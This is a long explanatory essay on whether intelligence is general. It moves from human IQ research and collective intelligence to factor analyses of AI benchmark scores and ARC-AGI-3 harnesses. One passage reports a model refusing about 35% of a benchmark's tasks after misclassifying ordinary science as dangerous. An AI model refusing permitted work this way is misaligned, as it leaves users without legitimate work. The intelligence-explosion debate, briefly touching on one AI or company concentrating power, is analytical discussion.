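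Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983), proposing seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalistic one for recognising plants, animals and other natural things. Gardner relied less on test scores than on studies of people with brain damage or exceptional abilities. A stroke can destroy someone's speech but leave their musical ability intact, and some people with severe general difficulties draw or calculate brilliantly.

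Such cases show that the brain has specialised parts, but not that ordinary people's abilities are uncorrelated. Thomson's ten dice are entirely separate and still produce a g factor. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and found a large g factor behind the more purely cognitive ones. Bodily skill was much less related to it. Gardner objects that pencil-and-paper tests can't capture what he means, but until someone measures the intelligences in another way, it is hard to know whether they are independent. Whether to call musical or athletic talent an intelligence may also be mainly a choice of words.

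Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, distinguished analytical, creative and practical intelligence. His tests of practical intelligence ask questions such as how a manager should handle a difficult colleague. In several studies, scores on these tests helped predict job performance and correlated only weakly with IQ. Linda Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the studies covered only a few occupations and provided far from enough evidence of a practical intelligence as important as g. The tests may also mainly measure what people have learned about a particular job.

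In a rural Kenyan village, Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children on their knowledge of herbal medicines. The children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests. This is a rare exception to the positive manifold. It probably arose because families differed in whether they valued schooling or local knowledge more, and time spent on one leaves less for the other. Correlations between learned skills therefore depend partly on which skills a society gives its children the chance to learn together.

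### Arithmetic in the street

Studies of arithmetic suggest that even one school subject may involve more than one skill. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets and in the markets of Recife, Brazil, and had between one and eight years of schooling. The researchers posed as customers and asked what purchases would cost or how much change was due. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test with the same kinds of numbers and operations.

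The children answered 98.2% of the 63 market questions correctly. On the 99 formal questions, they got 73.7% right when the sum was part of a short story and 36.8% when it was a bare calculation. At the market they worked in their heads and multiplied by repeated addition, pricing several coconuts by adding up smaller groups. On paper they tried to follow school routines and often mixed up the steps for addition and multiplication.

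The study tested only five children, all of whom were already working as sellers when the researchers found them. They all took the market test first, so the order could have affected the results, although practice on similar problems should have helped them on the formal test. The children may also have known the prices of common purchases by heart, in which case some of the correct answers behind the 98.2% came from memory.

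A much larger study in India answers most of these objections. MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* (2025) reports that economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues first tested 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. A researcher might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. A child was unlikely to have memorised that answer. By the second try, the children were right 95–98% of the time. Yet only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a standard school test. A second study, with 400 working children in Delhi, had similar results.

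The third study compared over 200 working and non-working children in Delhi on several kinds of problem:

| Problem | Working children correct | School children correct |
|---|---|---|
| Market transaction, against the clock and without paper | 85% | 10% |
| Division and subtraction with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
| Story about a boy buying two vegetables, without aids | about a third | under 1% |

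Each group struggled with the other's kind of arithmetic, so poor children's fear of exams can't fully explain the results. Banerjee thinks the school children "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". The working children seemed to use round numbers, for instance by turning 43 × 11 into 430 + 43.

The separation is partial. Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* found that child sweet sellers in Brazil who had been to school used limited parts of their school mathematics at work.

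These results are compatible with g, because a correlation doesn't depend on averages. If every child scored exactly 60 points lower on paper than at the market, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly. The studies do show that a test in one setting can badly underestimate what someone can do in another. They also count against the idea that a person who has learned a general method can apply it wherever it fits.

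### The racetrack

In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker challenged IQ more directly. They recruited 30 men who had for many years followed harness racing, in which horses pull light carts. They classed 14 as experts and 16 as non-experts, based on how well each man predicted the betting odds in ten real races. Both groups had an average IQ close to 100.

Each man then judged the odds in 50 imaginary match-ups between an unnamed horse and a standard rival, using facts such as past speeds, the driver's record and the state of the track. Ceci and Liker used statistical models to work out how the men combined these facts. The experts interpreted one fact in light of several others. For example, they counted a slow time less against a horse that had been forced to run wide. IQ was almost unrelated to the complexity of a man's reasoning, and some low-IQ experts reasoned in more complex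 ways than high-IQ non-experts.

The study has serious weaknesses, and Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry published a critical comment on it in 1988. With only 30 men, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.36. Expertise also meant predicting the odds, which depend on what other gamblers bet, and someone can be good at that without picking more winners. Finally, all the men had years of practice, and the study doesn't show how quickly each of them learned, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. A man with a high IQ might have become an expert in two years and a man with a low IQ in ten.

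The skill was also narrow. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn concluded in *A day at the stock market* that such knowledge does not transfer to an unfamiliar situation until someone points out the similarities. So the racetrack findings are good evidence that people with modest test scores can reason in very complex ways about something they know well. They are weaker evidence that IQ has nothing to do with expertise, and they do not support the idea that an expert in one field is generally clever.

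### Testing g in other cultures

If ability depends so much on setting, g might be a product of Western schools and tests. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for g where they thought it least likely to appear. They gathered existing test data from non-Western, non-industrialised countries and applied exploratory factor analysis, which determines the number of factors from the data and allows them to correlate.

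Russell Warne's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an article on the website of the testing company RIOT IQ, reports results from 50,103 people in 97 samples from 31 countries. A general factor of intelligence, g, appeared in 94 of the 97 samples and was about as strong as in Western samples. In 71 samples, the first analysis produced a single factor. The remaining 26 of the 97 first produced several factors, and in 23 of those, a second analysis, of the factors themselves, produced g.

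A separate study in Ecuador, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, gave 11 tests to 217 adults. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and there was again one general factor. The paper notes that the pattern also appears in non-human species, and researchers have looked for something similar in AI models.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that g is merely a Western artefact. But the analysis included only tests that someone had chosen to give. If a community values skills that no test covers, such as settling a quarrel or navigating open country, the data can't show whether those skills correlate positively with the others. The Kenyan children's knowledge of medicines suggests that some may not.

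Warne and Burningham also warn that their study gives no information about "the relative level of general cognitive ability in various societies". Comparing levels would require proof that a test works the same way in each culture, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. For instance, a question about escalators may measure reasoning in a city but familiarity with escalators in a village.

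Finding g in more countries also cannot settle what g is. A single general ability would produce positive correlations between test scores everywhere, but so would tests that draw on overlapping sets of modules, or abilities that help one another as children grow up. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to see what happens to other abilities when one changes. For example, they could train children's vocabulary and check whether their reasoning also improves.

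## Does intelligence belong to individuals or to groups?

An IQ test examines one person at a time, without books, a phone or anyone to ask, but people do most of their useful work with all three. If much of human ability lies in tools, institutions and other people, a machine that outdid any single brain might still achieve little on its own. François Chollet made this argument two years before he proposed his definition of intelligence. He was arguing against Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines.

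### Chollet's essay and two replies

Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* on 27 November 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long defended the idea of such an explosion, answered the essay passage by passage the following month in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He set aside his own case for a local takeoff and asked only whether Chollet's arguments worked. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote a shorter response on his blog and agreed with parts of Chollet's essay.

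Chollet starts from the premise that intelligence is situational, meaning that a mind works only with the body, upbringing and surroundings that suit it. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and says children who grow up in the wild can't learn language later. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist.

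The theorem doesn't prove this, because it gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern. Yudkowsky uses the example of a coin that may be biased. Under Laplace's rule, an eighteenth-century formula, the probability of heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. A program that always answers "73%" is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but poor for most others. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin and also adapts to the others. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one-third for heads, but a person spots the pattern and predicts almost every flip. None of these learners is universal, but some are clearly more general than others.

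Yudkowsky has a similar answer about the octopus. Someone at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as people learn to fly aeroplanes. As for the children, human brains evolved where other people were always present, so they may rely on company without getting most of their ability from it. The premise is right only in that every mind depends on its surroundings, which Yudkowsky never denied. Chollet's website now lists "general intelligence", the phrase he once rejected, among his primary interests and defines it as autonomous abstraction.

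Chollet's next premise is that the environment limits what a brain can do. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago had no books and few problems to practise on. Even today, people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world, so he expects an AI with a superhuman brain to achieve about as much as a clever person. Barak partly agrees. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose adult life was obscure, and says that people who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them.

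Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. Someone who judged by the cleverest chimpanzee would wrongly conclude that no primate could reach the Moon. He adds that no person working alone could reinvent the strategy of the board game Go and then beat the champions, yet the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself.

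This is a good reply to the argument from high IQs but a weaker guide to what an AI could do in the world at large, because Go has simple rules and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. A drug developer, however clever, has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

Chollet's third premise is that most human ability is stored in civilisation, in things like books, mathematics and computers. No individual could build an AI from scratch, and he concludes that no single AI could build a better one either. Yudkowsky points out that this conclusion also assumes that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Deep Blue had already disproved this for chess. He also cites a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. He argues that human groups pool their thinking badly because speech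 is slow and every newborn has to start learning from nothing, whereas software can copy knowledge from another program.

The chess game is a poor test of an individual against civilisation, because Kasparov had studied generations of other people's games. But the premise may help the other side. Much of what civilisation has stored is text, and an AI model can absorb more of it in training than any human could read. The model can't acquire the rest as easily, including laboratories, manual skills and ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

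Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Science, for example, produces tools that help science, but he thinks its progress is roughly linear because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He kept this view in a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, while accepting that one can speed up any problem-solving process.

Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree partly about how much research time is spent waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. If half of all research time were spent waiting for experiments and nothing shortened the wait, progress would only double. For progress to be 50 times faster, waiting could take up no more than about 2% of the original time. Yudkowsky expects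 fast thinkers to choose smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting, but neither he nor Chollet measures how much of the work is waiting.

The claim that progress is linear is the weakest part of the essay. Yudkowsky says a graph of world GDP refutes it, though he broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly and blames bureaucracy for this. Barak thinks science has been accelerating because better tools help people make better tools. He also thinks even a simulated population of average humans would speed it up further if it were larger and faster than ours. However, exponential growth need not be explosive. An economy that grows 3% a year grows exponentially but takes about 23 years to double.

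Chollet's premises therefore support the fairly modest conclusion that an AI that improves itself will need outside resources and will slow down where those are scarce. They don't show that it would slow down before overtaking everyone. They also don't show that power would stay dispersed, since one company could own the AI and buy the laboratories.

### The collective brain

Anthropologists have studied the claim about civilisation in much more detail. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons. They argue that an invention doesn't require a single genius, just as no single neuron has a thought. People copy whoever seems successful, often without understanding why a method works, and good variations spread while bad ones die out. Over generations this produces tools that nobody could have invented in one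 lifetime.

Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sources of new ideas. One is luck, as when mould drifted through Alexander Fleming's window and killed his bacteria, which led to penicillin. Another is small improvement, as with the incandescent light bulb, which at least 22 people had invented before Edison and Swan. The third is recombination, in which one person combines separate ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that these are examples rather than a systematic count.

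Population matters because copying is unreliable. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a group in which every learner copies the most skilled person. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill changes each generation by

−α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

- α is the usual shortfall, which is larger for harder skills.
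- β is how much the learners' results vary.
- N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm.

Suppose that learners of a difficult skill usually fall 7 points short and that β is 1. In a group of 100, the skill declines by 1.8 points per generation. In a group of 1,000, it rises by 0.5, because so many people try that somebody usually surpasses the teacher. The skill holds steady in a group of just over 600. If learners usually fall only 4 points short, a group of 31 is enough. A shrinking group should therefore lose its hardest skills first. Contact with neighbours has the same effect as a larger population because it gives people more experts to copy.

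Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested Henrich's model with less generous assumptions about learners and found that it largely held up. But when Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, replaced the model's definition of a complex skill with one from the economist Herbert Simon, population size mattered much less. They also found that existing evidence could not show which definition was right.

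### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. He argues that over about 8,000 years the island's small population lost useful technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

Others dispute both the cause and the extent of the loss. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject population size as the explanation. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology reporting that the lost bone tools were simple and that Tasmanians kept making more complex things, including canoes and clothes. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it. Because Tasmania is a single case, we can't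 separate the effects of its isolation from those of its climate and food.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools used by ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact, and the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives two examples from the study: a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, with more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, averaging 3.2 parts, while Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71, averaging 6.6. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had more than five times as many people as Tikopia but slightly fewer tools.

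Ten groups is a small sample, and studies elsewhere have had conflicting results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, describe an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups in which the risk of running out of food predicted the tools but population did not. In their own study of 40 groups of farmers and herders around the world, population accounted for 27% of the variance in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. They suggest that population may affect farmers more than hunter-gatherers, or may start to matter only above a certain size.

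Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that more people lead to better tools, because better tools also bring in more food, which supports more people. Muthukrishna and Henrich include this effect in their own account of how human brains evolved.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, though their tasks are much simpler than building a canoe. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people design virtual objects. Groups produced more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, and large groups with only partial contact did best. Reasoning ability also played an important part, so individual minds still matter in a group.

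*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes. Planes flew further over successive "generations" when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when participants learned from two or four, possibly because too many examples overloaded their memory. Even with one predecessor, the planes improved about as much as they did for people practising alone.

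Researchers who favour the collective brain hypothesis have since qualified it. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, write that people in very large groups find it hard to coordinate, and that too much contact can make everyone think alike. Specialisation helps with coordination. A doctor in New York, for example, can specialise in one part of the kidney because other doctors cover the rest. But the more narrowly people specialise, the harder they find it to understand each other.

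The evidence is quite strong that human technology depends on knowledge accumulated across many people, but mixed on whether adding more people reliably produces more of it.

### Do groups have a g factor?

If groups can be intelligent, some might do better than others at nearly every task, as some people do on mental tests. Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for this pattern in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources.

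Woolley and colleagues found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. One factor, which they called c, explained 43% of the variance between groups, while the next factor explained only 18%. The c score also helped predict how well a group played draughts against a computer. Yet it correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the most intelligent member's. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when a few people did not dominate the conversation, and when more members were women. Having more women seemed to help mostly because women scored better on the eyes test.

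Later results varied. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) found no such factor in groups that communicated by computer. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the published data and considered the support for c weak, partly because a few groups that made little effort could produce the same pattern. In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group performance. They found no benefit from turn-taking or from having more women in a group.

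A 2021 meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Christoph Riedl and colleagues again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The sample is far larger than Bates and Gupta's, but Woolley and Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the original study, also co-wrote this one, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

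It is therefore plausible that some groups are generally more effective than others, but how much members' IQ matters is still unsettled. The findings may conflict partly because of the samples. If all the groups in a study have members with similar IQs, IQ can't explain much of the difference between the groups. A general factor in groups also need not have a single cause, as Thomson showed for individuals with his dice.

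### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a ring of 2,000 spots, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. When none did, the solver was stuck and the next member took over. Groups of ten solvers picked at random reached about 94.5 on average, while groups of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

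Hong and Page also proved a theorem that rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that nobody can always find the best solution alone, and that whenever the group has a solution that isn't the best, somebody can improve it. The group must also be large and drawn from a far larger pool. Suppose Anna is the best engineer in such a pool but never notices faults in brakes, while Ben always does. A team of Annas, however large, will leave the brakes faulty, but a team that includes both engineers will fix them.

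In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the result. A big enough pool contains many copies of Anna, so the "best" group contains only Annas, while the random group is large enough to include every type of engineer, Anna among them. The theorem therefore compares one person's abilities with everybody's, and the outcome follows almost directly from the assumptions. She also objected that nothing in the model corresponds to human ability or diversity.

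The simulation relies on the random ring, though not on copies. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) tried smoother rings, where neighbouring spots have similar values, and found that groups of the best individuals could win on them. When a problem has a pattern, a solver who is good at one part of it tends to be good at other parts. Hong and Page give a reason to avoid teams whose members all have the same blind spots, but they don't show that a mixed team generally beats a team of experts.

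### Minds, tools and situations

Philosophers have questioned whether the mind is confined to the body. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Because Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it automatically, Clark and Chalmers argue that it does for him what memory does for Inga, and that he already believes the museum is at that address before he looks it up.

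Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that relying on something doesn't make it part of one's mind, just as relying on an oven doesn't make it part of the cook. This dispute may not matter much for questions about power. If somebody takes Otto's notebook, he loses the address whether the notebook was part of his mind or only a tool.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) similarly argues that an agent's task performance often drops sharply outside the context it has adapted to. One of its characters, Fred, does well in his own era but would do badly on a modern intelligence test.

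Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, denies that general intelligence is a property of a mind. He calls it "situative intelligence", an evaluation of how a system behaves in a particular context. Philosophers call such concepts thick because they both describe and evaluate. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also treats intelligence as a thick concept and compares it to health, which likewise involves a judgment about what is desirable.

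One objection is that Klotz doesn't keep to his own definition. He later calls general intelligence a "meta-capability" for acquiring other capabilities and warns that species with it endanger themselves, as even a well-aligned AGI would. Both claims are about something a species or machine carries from one situation to the next. Employers assume something similar when they hire someone who did well elsewhere. They may misjudge how much of that success was due to colleagues and equipment, but they can find out by seeing how the person does without them.

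## Are AI models generally capable or only good at some things?

Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark might consist of graduate-level science questions, another of bugs to fix in real software. As with Spearman's schoolchildren, we can ask whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

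The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, then calculate the correlation between each pair. When the correlations are high, the benchmarks provide largely the same information, and a few weighted sums of the scores, called components, can summarize them. The first component accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and the second accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Factor analysis, a related method, first separates out the variation specific to each benchmark.

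If K benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 54% of the variance, which is typical of human test scores. AI benchmarks correlate more strongly. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026. For that correlation, the formula gives 81%, and the actual figure was 79.4%. The leaderboard had 421 usable entries, many of them the same model at different settings, but the main results use only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

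Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers compare the components of real data with those of random tables of the same size. Zhu's first component had 9.53 times the variance of a single benchmark, while the first component of a random table rarely exceeds 1.79 times. The second was 0.91, below the random level of 1.57, so by this test there is one common factor.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' test scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) reports that comprehension explained the most shared variance, 33%. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests and found one general factor that explained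 about 66% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues (2024) summarised each model's abilities by its position on a few components, then used that position to predict its performance on other tasks.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that are too small and too similar. Zhu adds that the answer also depends on the rule for counting factors. A 2026 study of 60 models used a more lenient rule and found eight factors.

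Most newer studies have found one large factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of its core benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar factor in tests of creativity, and controlling for fluid reasoning reduced it only slightly, from 81.5% to 76.8%.

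| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the groups contain only eight and four models, too few to establish a trend, and he presents the result as provisional.

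### Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at any value of the index, so Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests. A single number makes sense only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component captured about half the variance in scores, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. In another analysis, Epoch found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so a model that ranks high in mathematics tends to rank high in programming too.

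The index is an indirect measure of breadth. It places each model on a common scale, but two models with the same value could be good at different things. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

Epoch also found a second, much smaller component, barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. An Epoch employee immediately recognised this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

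Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models would get nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and each needs its own work, so models are broadly capable only because customers want every ability and developers work on them all. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

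### Why models might share a factor

Later models are better at almost everything, and this alone makes benchmarks correlate. If release date explains 60% of the variance in each of two benchmarks that otherwise have nothing in common, they will still correlate at 0.6. Krakauer found that date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in his five benchmarks. When he removed the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the same adjustment lowered the main factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be zero or twice as large.

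Release date explains part of the general factor, but probably not most of it. Size may also explain some of it, since developers release small models alongside large ones. The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights in a model. When Kearns controlled for size in a different set of models, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size could improve several separate skills at once, just as a rich hospital may have both better heart surgeons and better eye surgeons than a poor one.

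Models also learn from much the same text. If models that have learned more of the internet do better on both a law benchmark and a medicine benchmark, scores on the two will correlate. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence". Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and train for all of them at once, which can make the scores rise together.

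The benchmarks are also a narrow selection, which matters because a set of near-duplicate tests will always produce a strong general factor. Most are text tasks that a computer can mark. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard and found that answers to some questions were related even after accounting for the ability the questions were supposed to measure.

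The factor is still useful for prediction. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of paid work, such as customer service and professional documents, from their scores on the other tests. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81%, a small gain that appears real but disappeared with a different type of statistical model. A buyer who knows only a model's average score therefore has most of the information benchmarks can provide, but such predictions work equally well in the deep world and the contingent one.

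### Uneven abilities

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in the autumn of 2026, came first on a widely used index of nine evaluations. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) notes that it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and Meta's Muse Wonder at knowledge work, although Muse Wonder was nine points behind it overall. Gemini also had the best score on a test that rewards correct recall and penalises invented facts, but that score was only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

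The next table compares it with two rivals in November 2026, using figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
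| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Control of a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | not reported |

Each model is better in some areas than others, but the gaps are mostly modest, except in robotics. This is roughly what one would expect if a large common factor affected performance in all areas and developers specialised their models to some extent.

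Uneven capability usually means that a model fails at tasks that look easier than the ones it can do. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, and was puzzled in July 2026 when the model scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, tried Fable 5.2 on a range of ambitious projects and called it "jagged AGI".

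A model can score poorly on tasks it is able to do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused about 35% of the tasks on one benchmark, sometimes because its safeguards misclassified ordinary science as dangerous biology or hacking.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the surrounding software

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test. At each step the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted moves. There are no instructions, so it has to work out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people playing for the first time, so it is fairly close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says humans can solve every game, although OpenAI estimates that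 the average human tester would score only about 48%.

A model can't play a game by itself. Other software, called a harness, has to show it the grid, pass on its moves and control what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with this harness in September 2026. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a lower cost.

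OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect two months earlier. Under the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again. It also lost its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Memory also mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

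The Standard harness seems to have hidden some of what Astra could do. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. A chess player who forgot her plan after every move would play much worse than usual, but if a memory aid fixed the problem, we would not say that her ability was in the aid. The model clearly matters too, since Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It reports both scores because the Standard one allows a like-for-like comparison between developers.

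Other harnesses contribute more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. Zeng and colleagues report 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% for a pair of Claude models, without any change to the weights. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% without its harness. ARC Prize has not verified the results of Zeng and colleagues, and the Strands figure is self-reported. If the results hold up, the harness designers supplied part of the method, and outsiders can add a good deal of ability to a model they don't own and couldn't have trained.

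But the boundary is not fixed. Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. Human designers had done this work for the other models. Asking whether this ability is in the model or in its tools is much like asking whether Otto's memory is in his notebook.

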